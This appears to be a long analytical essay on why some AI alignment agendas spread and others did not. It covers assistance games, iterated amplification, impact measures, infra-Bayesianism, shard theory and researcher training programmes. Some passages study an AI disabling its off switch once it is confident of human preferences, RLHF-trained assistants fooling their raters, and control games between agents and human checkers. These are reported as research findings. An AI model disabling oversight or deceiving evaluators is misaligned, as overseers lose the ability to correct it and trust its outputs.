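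Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but found the same trade-off. They thought a robot should not always defer, and that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not give the child an off switch. They also found that a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was easier to stop but less useful.

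Their argument assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then choose for itself. The robot would also have less reason to wait for the human's decision as it became surer of what the human wanted.

### Groups outside Berkeley

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) produced much of the later work, but groups with no Berkeley author soon contributed too. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Wängberg, Everitt, Hutter and others, represented the robot's uncertainty as a random choice made by nature before play begins, a standard device in game theory. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli and colleagues had the human send signals from which the robot estimates preferences. They proved that the robot never disables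 the switch if the human is fully rational. If the human is less rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

In multi-agent learning, Büning and colleagues studied two agents that act at the same time, only one of which knows the reward. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) points out that good partners may need to do entirely different tasks, so the learner can't succeed just by copying the other agent.

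Roboticists took an interest early, partly because several of the framework's developers were roboticists. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gave the framework its own subsection, but this was not independent recognition, since Pieter Abbeel co-wrote both the survey and the founding paper. The survey also cautioned that in complicated robot experiments, people may find it easier to demonstrate a task well than to work out the best way to teach it.

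There is much less evidence that assistance games have spread into economics. The founders borrowed from principal–agent theory, an economic account of how an employer can give a worker the right incentives. The closest work in the other direction is from Stanford's business school. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch problem to repeated decisions, but it addresses the control of AI agents rather than an economic question.

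### What companies have used

OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek have described training their assistants with some mixture of human comparisons, AI judges, rubrics and automatic checks. The most direct evidence that companies don't also use assistance games is a statement in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) that nobody had yet applied them to modern agents built on language models. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a co-author, had good reason to mention any major company that used his framework, though a company could be using it without saying so.

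Gensyn, which runs a network for sharing computing power, is a small exception. Its *Introducing BlockAssist* presents a Minecraft assistant based on published Berkeley research, and its *Introducing CodeAssist* presents a programming tutor. The tutor combines an unmodified language model with a small model that uses the lines of code a user keeps or deletes to learn when to help. Gensyn promoted the approach mainly as a cheaper source of preference data than RLHF. It called CodeAssist a research prototype and now lists both products as legacy software that it no longer actively maintains.

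### Why the framework was hard to use

Assistance games take a lot of computation to solve. The founding paper made them easier by turning the two-player game into a problem for a single decision-maker with hidden information, but the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible goals, so 1,000 world states and 20 goals make 20,000 hidden states. A reviewer for NIPS (2016), the conference that accepted the paper, thought the simplification made the model usable for small problems. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still described planning as too slow for a robot to do while it works, and offered an exact solution only for cases where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

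The difficulty is partly fundamental. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents efficient algorithms for a human and an assistant who play repeatedly. Over many rounds, the pair is guaranteed to approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward from the best fixed strategies. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. This limit applies to the worst case, so real tasks may be easier.

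The robot also needs an accurate model of how people behave. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) found that a robot does worse when it reads lessons into the behaviour of someone who isn't teaching than when it treats someone who is teaching as simply doing the task. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studied people who are still discovering what they like, and found that a robot that ignores this can do worse than no robot. RLHF also relies on a model of human choice, but a much simpler one.

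Language models raised further problems. The early games had a short, fixed list of goals, whereas a user can ask a chatbot for almost anything and change the request halfway through. Developers also can't specify how a trained network reasons. They can reward it for helpful behaviour, but it might learn to behave helpfully on the training examples without tracking its uncertainty about what people want, in which case the off-switch argument would no longer apply.

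Lawrence Chan, who worked on the bandit paper as an intern at CHAI, looked back on the agenda in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. He thought such frameworks had gained little traction because they were too hard to apply to large models and had not been very fruitful even as theory. He added in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* that his own project had never shown how to turn its main insight into a practical algorithm. This is one participant's opinion, but he was criticising work he had spent 19 months on.

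By 2022, companies also had less reason to solve these problems, because RLHF already produced assistants that customers liked. This helps explain why so few companies returned to them after ChatGPT. It can't explain the earlier neglect, because RLHF had no commercial success then either. Technical difficulty is a better explanation for that period.

### Is RLHF an assistance game?

Defenders of the framework can reply that companies have been using a simple assistance game all along. Christiano and colleagues noted in 2017 that their method could be seen as an instance of the framework in which the human acts only by stating preferences.

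RLHF fits a two-phase version of the assistance game described in the founding paper, in which the robot first learns from the human and then acts alone. The human's comparisons form the learning phase, and the finished assistant's work forms the second. Because the robot can learn nothing more about the human's goal in the second phase, its best strategy is to maximise its average estimate of the reward. A reward model's score is a reasonable approximation of this average.

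But the two-phase version leaves out the features that made assistance games attractive for safety. The off-switch result depends on a robot that can still learn from the human's decision. A robot in the second phase cannot, so it has no reason to ask questions or wait for approval. RLHF also trains the assistant to maximise the learned score, whereas the robot in an assistance game receives the human's true reward. An assistant trained with RLHF can therefore score higher by fooling the people who compare its answers.

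The reply is therefore correct as a classification, but it is weak evidence that the agenda spread, because a company can use RLHF without having heard of assistance games.

### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to make assistance games practical. In its Minecraft game, a human can see the plan of a house and an assistant has to work it out from the human's actions. Earlier studies had used fewer than 20 possible goals, but this game had about 10⁴⁰⁰. The players built on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten block types, counting air. They gained 1 point for each correct change and lost 1 for each incorrect change.

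An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm barely helped, because most of its guesses early in training were wrong and it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated working out the goal from deciding what to do. Their neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for games such as chess and Go, uses these predictions to compare possible actions.

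The method also needed a simulated human to train with. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions, trained a model to imitate them and added some planning so that it built at a realistic speed. They then compared assistants on houses that were not in the training set:

| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
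| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the rest.

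This is good evidence that assistance games can work with far more goals than before, but it doesn't show that they beat RLHF. The imitation-trained assistant corresponds only to the first stage of a chatbot's training, and it learned from a human expert in just nine of the recorded sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues left out a full RLHF comparison because a single Minecraft action, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge in isolation. All eight authors were at Berkeley, including Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, two of the framework's originators, so Gensyn's prototype, which followed the same design, is better evidence that the idea has spread.

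### Language-model assistants and oversight

Laidlaw and colleagues also outlined a version for chatbots, in which one language model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant completed it. Ma and colleagues extended the framework to let goals change during a conversation. A shopper might begin by asking for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12 and later rule out dairy. A language model proposes goals, drops unlikely ones and ranks the rest. On shopping, household and programming tasks, this method matched users' wishes better than methods that did not track goals explicitly, but most of the users were simulated.

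Researchers in Singapore and Oxford later developed a method for deciding when an assistant should ask a question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares the expected value of asking with that of acting at once. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, a correct response is worth 10 and a wrong one nothing, and having to answer a question or make a correction subtracts 1. If the user can't correct mistakes, asking first is better, since it is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and acting at once is worth 5. If the user can, a correction is needed only half the time, so acting at once is worth 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 1) = 9.5, which is more than asking.

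On a household planning test, again with simulated users, the method satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. No author was at Berkeley, so this is a clear case of independent researchers applying assistance games to language models.

Overman and Bayati's oversight game is closer to the original off-switch problem. At each step, an AI agent chooses whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust it or check. Overman and Bayati proved that under certain conditions, including a penalty to the agent for asking, the human is not made worse off when the agent benefits from acting alone more often. Developers would have to set the rewards and penalties to meet these conditions. In a test with simulated software tools, two 30-billion-parameter language models played the agent and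 the human and learned to avoid many unsafe actions, such as giving the wrong guests access to a smart lock.

Companies may want assistants that ask better questions without wanting the rest of the theory. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train language models to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and reports more completed tasks and shorter conversations. A developer could adopt this technique without modelling the user as a player in a game or giving the assistant a reason to accept being switched off.

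## Agendas that stayed with their founders

Assistance games had little effect on AI companies, but researchers at several universities kept working on them. Other agendas never gained even an academic following. Any explanation of why RLHF or sparse autoencoders spread also has to explain why those agendas didn't.

To avoid picking failures that suit a theory, this comparison includes only agendas that have a name, that their founders set out in public, and that outsiders have had at least three years to join. Iterated amplification, impact measures such as attainable utility preservation, infra-Bayesianism and shard theory all meet these criteria, yet depended heavily on their founders. The four cases are not independent, because Alex Turner co-founded two of the agendas. All four are also fairly well known, so the comparison misses agendas that disappeared without trace.

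Outsiders may never try an agenda, may try it and drop it, or may use its ideas under another name. Searching for the agenda's name would give similar results in all three cases, even though the agenda may have been too hard for outsiders to start working on in the first case and may have succeeded in the third.

### The yearly reviews

Three annual reviews list the people working on each agenda and usually estimate the number of full-time staff. They are *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*.

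| Agenda | Staff, 2023 | Staff, 2024 | Staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which includes infra-Bayesianism | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Shard theory | 4 | 1–10, including its "descendents" | Related work appears under other headings |
| Activation engineering (steering a model by changing its internal activity) | About 20 | 10 or more | 20–100 |

For comparison, the 2023 estimate for ambitious mechanistic interpretability was about 80 people. But a staff of three is not unusual, since many agendas in all three reviews have fewer than ten.

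These numbers are rough guesses. The 2023 reviewers expected their list to contain more than ten inaccurate claims, and one researcher said it credited him with a grant he never received. The lead reviewer also disclosed that he had worked with Turner's "Team Shard". In 2025 the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and warned that leaving someone out was not strong evidence against their relevance. A commenter from AE Studio, a company with its own entry that year, reported that the titles of three papers listed there were invented, although the links led to real work.

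Arb Research also organised the 2025 list less around charismatic individuals and more around types of solution. An agenda known mainly by its founder's name could therefore disappear from the list even if everyone involved kept working on it.

### Iterated amplification and Ought

Iterated amplification is meant for questions that a person cannot answer or judge alone but can break into easier ones. The person asks several copies of a model the easier questions and combines their answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it more useful in the next round.

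Suppose the person wants to know where a card ends up after the same shuffle is repeated 64 times. They can ask the model where the card is after 32 shuffles, then where a card starting from that position would be after another 32. A model that can answer for 32 shuffles can therefore help produce training answers for 64. Going from one shuffle to 64 takes six doublings.

In their 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five toy tasks. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program, rather than a person, broke up the questions, so the results gave no evidence about whether people can break up real problems.

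Ought, a small research organisation, tried to find out. None of the five researchers on its main published experiment had co-written the 2018 paper, although Christiano publicly supported the organisation. The experiment used people and no machine learning. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined them. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges collectively found any step unlikely, the whole claim failed.

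Ought (2020) analysed 2,722 judgements on 49 of these arguments. When judges saw only the claim, they did no better than chance. With the fullest arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. However, the researchers chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data, and two other reasonable rules gave 59% and 55%. One-step arguments gave an accuracy of 65%, too close to 69% to show that further decomposition had helped.

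Many mistakes came from evidence that was hard to break into pieces. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The review called the activists "kids" and "brats", and only scattered remarks, such as a mention of a college graduate, showed that they were older, so no short quotation could correct the impression.

Requiring every step to pass also rejects more true claims as arguments get longer. If judges wrongly reject a sound step 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a true claim with four steps passes 66% of the time (0.9⁴). With 100 steps, it almost never passes. Ought hoped to reach much deeper arguments, which would have required far more reliable judgements or a less strict rule.

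Evans, one of the researchers, presented the experiment on LessWrong as a way to learn whether amplification and debate could work. A reader later asked there what had become of the project and what that implied for the approach. Ought had by then turned to forecasting tools and later to Elicit, an AI research assistant. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) described the organisation as an applied machine-learning lab in *Ought's theory of change*.

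The founders believed they were still pursuing decomposition. Andreas Stuhlmüller, posting as stuhlmueller, called Elicit a bet that developers could train powerful AI on subtasks that people understand, which he thought might be safer than training it end to end. But when someone asked whether anyone outside Elicit still studied the idea, Ought's chief operating officer, posting as jungofthewon, answered "not sure". Ought had given newcomers material to work with, releasing its full dataset in 2020 and a code library and a tutorial for language models in 2022.

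Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei, who wrote the 2018 paper, had also moved to other work by 2024. Christiano was at the US AI Safety Institute, Shlegeris was working on AI control at Redwood Research, and Amodei was running Anthropic. The 2023 and 2024 reviews each had two sentences on task decomposition.

Parts of amplification outlasted the programme. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a version in which a person assisted by the model also inspects the model as it changes, so the same arrangement provides both training and oversight. Prover–estimator debate also breaks a claim into parts. Christiano and colleagues had already noted that debate, which dates from the same period as amplification, shared this recursive structure. The main difference was that amplification gets answers to the subquestions from independent copies of the model, while debate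 gets them from opponents trained to defend a position.

Google DeepMind also has an "amplified oversight" team, though the shared word is weak evidence that its work descends from this agenda. A more direct link is William Saunders, one of Ought's five researchers, who moved to OpenAI and led its 2022 paper on self-criticism, a close forerunner of constitutional AI's first stage. Ought, an outside group, thus took up the agenda and dropped it, while other oversight research absorbed the underlying idea.

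### Impact measures

An impact measure discourages a system from changing the world more than its task requires. In simplified form, attainable utility preservation scores each action as follows:

Adjusted reward = task reward − λ × (|change in ability to achieve goal 1| + |change in ability to achieve goal 2| + …)

The formula measures each change relative to doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for crossing a room by a short route that breaks a vase, and 9 for going round. Breaking the vase changes its ability to achieve the other goals by a total of 8, while going round changes it by 1. If λ is 0.5, the short route scores 10 − 4 = 6 and the detour scores 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, so the robot goes round. The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, so it also discourages the robot from acquiring power it doesn't need.

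Other researchers were interested in the problem from the start. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a related impact measure, which penalized an action based on how far it reduced the system's ability to reach other situations. They developed it independently, so it is not an example of ideas spreading from Turner's group.

Newcomers could also test their ideas in existing environments. In 2017 DeepMind released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple environments that included a puzzle in which a careless robot pushes a box into a corner and cannot get it out. The Partnership on AI released SafeLife in 2019, with larger worlds in which a system earned points for changing some patterns and had to avoid disturbing others. In 2020 Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli reported that attainable utility preservation reduced side effects in SafeLife, even when it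 used only one randomly generated extra goal.

Impact measures had a clearly defined problem, academic papers and shared environments, all of which should have helped them spread. Turner nevertheless moved on, first to theorems about why many different goals give a system reason to seek power, and then in 2022 to shard theory. The 2023 review had no separate heading for impact measures, though it listed a two-person project on the related problem of formally defining disempowerment.

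The move to language models was probably one obstacle. In a small simulated world, researchers can train a system to estimate how well it could achieve each extra goal. For a chatbot, it is much less clear what those goals should be, or what doing nothing would mean when a user has asked a question. The 2026 paper on calibrating conservatism fits this explanation, because its version of the penalty no longer depends on such goals. A few outsiders worked on impact measures for several years before interest faded, and at least one later group has reused the penalty under the name "scalable oversight".

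### Infra-Bayesianism

A conventional Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses and usually assumes that one of them is correct. That assumption is unrealistic when the world is far more complicated than anything the agent can represent. Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. Each hypothesis is then a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the action with the best average result under the least favourable distribution in the set.

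Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 70%, and judges each option by its worst case. An outdoor event is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, while an indoor event is worth 5 either way. At a 70% chance of rain, the outdoor event is worth only 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, so the agent chooses the indoor event. A Bayesian who used the midpoint, a 45% chance of rain, would value the outdoor event at 5.5 and choose it.

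Learning is harder, because an agent that simply updates every distribution in the set on new evidence may abandon a plan it had good reason to make. The founders' update rule prevents this by also tracking what the agent stood to gain or lose in the outcomes that did not happen.

In 2023 the reviewers named only Vanessa Kosoy under her learning-theoretic agenda. They added her co-founder, who posts as Diffractor, in 2024 and Gergely Szücs in 2025. The six outputs Arb Research listed for 2025 include an introduction by Brittany Gelb and a technical paper by Marcus Ogren, neither of whom is among the three named staff.

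Kosoy has also taught newcomers through MATS. One of them, Dávid Matolcsi, put in the work to learn the theory and wrote the critique that all three reviews cite. By 2024 he was working on a different theoretical agenda at the Alignment Research Center.

The subject has become easier to learn since the founders' original sequence of posts. Newcomers can now use a set of exercises, Gelb's introduction and lectures listed in the 2024 review, but they still need a good deal of mathematics. In *Lessons from an ambitious alignment program*, an organiser says that preparing research guides to several theoretical subjects was far harder than expected, even for more technical colleagues, and delayed the start of the programme. The organiser planned to begin next time with a reading list that included the infra-Bayesian exercises.

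A lack of money doesn't seem to fully explain why the agenda didn't spread. In 2025 it had four listed funders, including the UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), though the only public total for 2023–24 was a modest $123,000. The founders, including Kosoy, also stayed with the programme, whereas Christiano and Turner left theirs. Its subfield had only 27 papers in the three-conference count.

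Kosoy's reasons for staying with infra-Bayesianism may also have limited its audience. In a note to the 2024 review, she wrote that she did not believe plain foundation models would be transformative, and that any that were would be doing reinforcement learning implicitly. A researcher who shares this view has good reason to work on a general theory of agents. But most people who entered alignment after ChatGPT wanted to study language models, and infra-Bayesianism gave them no experiments to run on those models.

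Of the four agendas, this one has been taken up the least. Its founders have trained students in it and new authors have joined the work, but no independent group has adopted it.

### Shard theory

Shard theory concerns what a system comes to want when developers train it with rewards. Pope and Turner argued that reward strengthens whichever computations led to the rewarded action, in the circumstances where that action occurred, rather than teaching the system to seek reward or a single goal that the reward represents. For example, a robot rewarded for picking up litter in a park may acquire an impulse to approach litter when it sees some, without any general desire for reward or for clean parks. Each such influence on behaviour is a shard, and what the robot does depends on which shards a situation activates and how strong they are.

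The founders used human values as their main evidence, arguing that people also learn from rewards without wanting only reward. If the theory is right, developers need to find training methods that give human-friendly shards enough influence over the system's decisions, rather than specify a perfect goal.

Shard theory began as a series of essays and drew a lot of attention. The 2023 review listed five critics and the 2024 review eight. But a newcomer had no standard experiment to repeat and no score to improve, and it was not obvious how to recognise a shard inside a network. Turner's team, several of whom had come through MATS, looked for one in a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, as if two influences were competing.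 The team could make the network largely ignore the cheese by subtracting a pattern of internal activity associated with it.

This experiment was easier to build on than the theory. The team soon used the same kind of intervention to steer language models. By 2024 the reviewers described shard theory's descendants as "more of an empirical ML agenda". One of these was gradient routing, which confines what a network learns from chosen data to a chosen part of the network, so that developers can later remove that part. The 2025 review lists it under unlearning, the removal of unwanted knowledge or abilities.

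The founders' own work changed in the same direction. By 2023 Pope was also studying how to supervise AI systems that improve other AI systems. In 2025 Turner was at Google DeepMind, where his listed work included research on steering Gemini and on training methods to prevent bad behaviour from generalising.

Activation engineering kept growing without Turner and Pope. The 2025 review estimates that it has 20 to 100 full-time staff and names 12 researchers, neither of them included. Some of this growth would have happened without shard theory, because Andy Zou and others developed similar techniques at about the same time. The growth is also poor evidence that the theory is correct, since a researcher can steer a model by changing its internal activity without believing that its values consist of shards.

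## Students, fellows and training programmes

Vanessa Kosoy mentored newcomers through MATS, but no independent group took up her infra-Bayesianism agenda, so training newcomers is evidently not enough to make an agenda spread. One reason may be that doctoral students and fellows often leave with a supervisor's skills and contacts but then work on something else.

### Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley

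Stuart Russell, one of the originators of assistance games, directs CHAI at Berkeley. CHAI (2020) announced that three of its doctoral students had accepted jobs: Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT, Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton and Rohin Shah at DeepMind. CHAI's *Our People* lists where many others went.

| Former student | Destination | Relation to assistance games |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT | Kept the agenda, and co-wrote a 2025 study applying it to language-model agents |
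| Jaime Fernández Fisac | Princeton | Kept part of it, planning to study robots that use models of human thinking |
| Rohin Shah | Google DeepMind | Studied assistants that learn what a user wants, then joined a company safety team |
| Sam Toyer | OpenAI | Works on model safety, with an interest in agents that infer preferences |
| Michael Dennis | Google DeepMind | Works on generating training environments automatically |
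| Smitha Milli | Meta | Studies how systems such as Twitter's ranking algorithm affect people |
| Lawrence Chan | METR, which evaluates AI models | Changed to testing language models |

Hadfield-Menell was an originator of the agenda before he moved to a new university. Fisac is better evidence of spread because he did not co-write the founding paper. At Berkeley, he had worked on a version of the game in which the human teaches deliberately and the robot assumes the human is teaching.

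DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta all hired people from Russell's centre, yet AI companies have made little visible use of assistance games. At least one DeepMind employee had written his doctorate on closely related problems, so a shortage of trained people can't fully explain the neglect. This strengthens the case that the framework was too hard to apply.

Some graduates may never have worked on the framework. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) listed assistance games as one of five research areas at the centre, alongside recommender systems, adversarial robustness, cooperation between agents and social impacts. Adam Gleave, who graduated that year and went to the research organisation FAR.ai, had helped find a simple strategy that beat superhuman Go programs.

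### Jacob Steinhardt and Sam Bowman

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, earned his doctorate at Stanford under Percy Liang and then worked at OpenAI. According to LawZero's page *Jacob Steinhardt*, he now runs a research group at Berkeley and Transluce, a non-profit that builds public tools for understanding AI systems. He also mentors for MATS, whose page *Jacob Steinhardt* lists six areas of interest, from interpretability to forecasting. His trainees could take up any of these, so their careers would be weak evidence of how any one agenda spreads.

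Sam Bowman's group at New York University concentrated on debate, an agenda that came from outside the group. Bowman's job at Anthropic then connected the group to that company. MATS provided another connection. Bowman and Meg Tong, a MATS fellow, both co-wrote a 2023 study of sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they want to hear. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* also lists the university's alignment group among the places that have hired MATS alumni.

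Johannes Treutlein's career shows how hard it is to separate these routes. He spent the summer of 2022 as a MATS fellow with Evan Hubinger and co-wrote a paper with him on the risks of models trained to predict. He then began a doctorate at CHAI, where he continued working on his fellowship topic and published a follow-up on rewarding honest predictions. He joined Anthropic in 2024.

### Four short programmes

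The short programmes train far more people than these university groups. ARENA teaches a fixed course in London. One week covers interpretability, including induction heads and sparse autoencoders, and another covers reinforcement learning, including RLHF. SPAR pairs newcomers with mentors for part-time, remote projects. Anthropic runs a fellowship in which its researchers pitch ideas and fellows choose among them. MATS brings fellows to Berkeley or London to work full-time with a mentor.

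| Programme | Length | Size | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, with an optional 6–12 months more | 631 participants since late 2021 | More than 220 papers; 75% of alumni work in the field |
| ARENA | 5 weeks | 26 finishers in June 2026, from 571 applicants | Average self-rated skill in interpretability rose from 3.7 to 6.4 out of 10 |
| SPAR | 3 months | More than 130 projects in spring 2026 | None given in the announcement |
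| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 | Over 65% published; over 35% later joined Anthropic |

Anthropic's fellows programme has grown quickly from a pilot planned for 10 to 15 people. Its fellows publish useful methods, including an open-source way to trace the steps behind a model's answer. But the company pays and supervises them, so their work does not count as independent. A third of them stay on at Anthropic, so their later work will not count as independent either.

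SPAR makes it easier for former trainees to become mentors. In *Apps now open for Spring 2026*, SPAR asks mentors for research experience like that of a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow, and invites them to use the programme to advance their own agendas. Someone could therefore learn an agenda from its founder one year and teach it the next to people with no direct link to the founder.

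### How a mentor stream works

MATS divides each cohort into streams, each with one or more mentors working on a shared research agenda. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, according to MATS (2026), an analysis of how the programme selects its fellows. After two rounds of screening, partly by a language model, about 600 remained and applied to particular streams. Mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted, and around 120 people received offers, about one in 18 of those who had originally applied.

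Neel Nanda selects applicants for his MATS stream separately. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he asked applicants for early 2026 to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they had learned. He planned to invite the best 32 or so to five weeks of paid online training, ending with a two-week research sprint in pairs. About eight of them would then spend 12 weeks in Berkeley, working in pairs on a paper.

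Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. With four pairs, he spends 72 hours in scheduled meetings over the 12-week programme, which normally produces four papers. That excludes selection, training and messages between meetings, but it explains how he could mentor 50 junior researchers and supervise more than 30 MATS papers in three years while working full-time at Google DeepMind. He sees his main contribution as judging which problems to choose and when to abandon them, a skill that takes years to learn but little time to apply.

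The people who do not reach the last stage also help the agenda spread. In the summer 2025 round, Nanda helped eight to ten of them turn their sprint projects into papers, and five found other mentors in the programme.

### What Nanda's fellows did next

Seven of Nanda's former fellows were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies by August 2025. One of them, Arthur Conmy, leads a team under Nanda at DeepMind. Two other former fellows, one of them Joseph Bloom, lead teams at the UK AI Security Institute. By the same date, Bloom had mentored newcomers in another programme, LASR, with which he published a paper on absorption, a known flaw of sparse autoencoders.

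The fellows' topics have changed with their mentor's interests. Nanda had lost faith in complete reverse engineering, and in 2025 he told applicants that he would be more excited by projects on models' high-level behaviour or on practical uses of interpretability. He also gave them a long list of suggestions. His ICLR 2026 papers, listed in ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel*, show the same preference. They cover models that recognise when someone is testing them and how to interpret written reasoning. Reasoning models had also become common by then, so other researchers might have chosen these subjects without his influence.

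Mentors can pass on doubts about a method as well as enthusiasm for it. Joshua Engels was a fellow in Nanda's MATS stream when he co-wrote one of the leading negative results on sparse autoencoders, a method Nanda had helped develop. Nanda was also a co-author, so the paper is better evidence that Nanda was willing to test his own field's favourite method than that his fellows criticise him independently. Engels had written several good interpretability papers before he joined the stream, and may well have reached the same result without it.

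Some mentors' fellows move further from their mentor's work. MATS profiles several of Hubinger's fellows on its website. Treutlein continued Hubinger's work, but Jesse Hoogland became interested in how abilities develop during training and now runs Timaeus, which pursues that as a separate agenda. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, and Nina Panickssery published an influential paper on steering language models, a subject closer to Turner's work. MATS chose to profile these people because they were successful, so their examples show that a stream can produce new agendas, but not how often it does.

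### Who gets credit for a fellow's paper

MATS led 48 papers in the three-conference count, the most of any safety organisation ranked. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, led 46, and Google DeepMind led 42.

The counting rules favoured MATS. A fellowship could rank as the lead organisation even if a paper mentioned it only in the acknowledgements, whereas a company had to supply the lead authors. Under a looser rule that counted any paper with an affiliated author, the companies ranked highest, with DeepMind ahead of OpenAI (74 papers) and Anthropic (51). MATS's 48 papers are only 2% of the 2,328 in the count, so its own output accounts for little of the field's growth. Its alumni's later papers could account for much more, but the counting method could not identify them.

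One could reasonably credit the study by Kantamneni and colleagues to MATS, MIT or DeepMind, since Engels was a MATS fellow, Max Tegmark is a professor at MIT, and Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked at DeepMind. Counting it once for each institution would make the method's critics look more numerous than they were.

Programmes can also credit a cohort with work it did not do. MATS's list of notable outputs from its summer 2024 cohort includes contributions to a debate paper that won a prize at the ICML conference. Khan and colleagues published that paper in February, before the summer programme began, so any fellows who contributed must have come from an earlier cohort.

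### Gaps in the alumni data

Programmes learn what happened to their alumni mainly by asking them. In a 2024 MATS survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong. But only 72 people replied, or 46% of those asked. The rate among everyone asked could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the others had published, to 85%, if all of them had.

A 2025 survey by MATS had 123 respondents. According to the analysis, successful alumni were more likely to reply, so the results should be treated as an upper bound. Even that may give the results too much credit, because some of the figures conflict. For one recent cohort, 94% of respondents are listed at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier laboratories, which is hard to reconcile with a question about current employers.

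Respondents most often said that MATS had helped them by improving their research or technical skills (32 mentions), but 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A stronger CV or a reference helps someone get a job in the field whether or not they continue the mentor's agenda.

Publication records avoid the problem of missing replies. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts papers by alumni of each cohort, and separates those who left after the main programme from those who stayed for an extension:

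| Cohort | Left after the main programme, with at least one publication | Stayed for an extension, with at least one publication |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

In every cohort, fellows who stayed for an extension were more likely to publish. Extra months of funding and supervision could explain this, but so could selection, since fellows with promising projects had more reason to apply for an extension and more chance of getting one. It is also unclear how much of the whole programme's publication record is due to selection. In the two cohorts for which reviewers had scored applicants' earlier publications, that score was the best single predictor of whether an applicant published afterwards.

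ARENA's figures also give reason to doubt that its course led to participants' jobs. Six of the 26 participants in the summer 2026 course had full-time AI safety positions lined up by the end, but all six had received or accepted their offers before it started. Eight participants already had experience in the field when they arrived, and some of them may be among those six.

### Do programmes spread agendas or follow demand?

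In winter 2023–24, 44% of the research by MATS fellows was on interpretability. MATS planned to reduce this to 35% the following summer and to raise work on oversight and control from 17% to 27%. MATS said interpretability would remain the largest track partly because it attracted the most interest from applicants and potential mentors.

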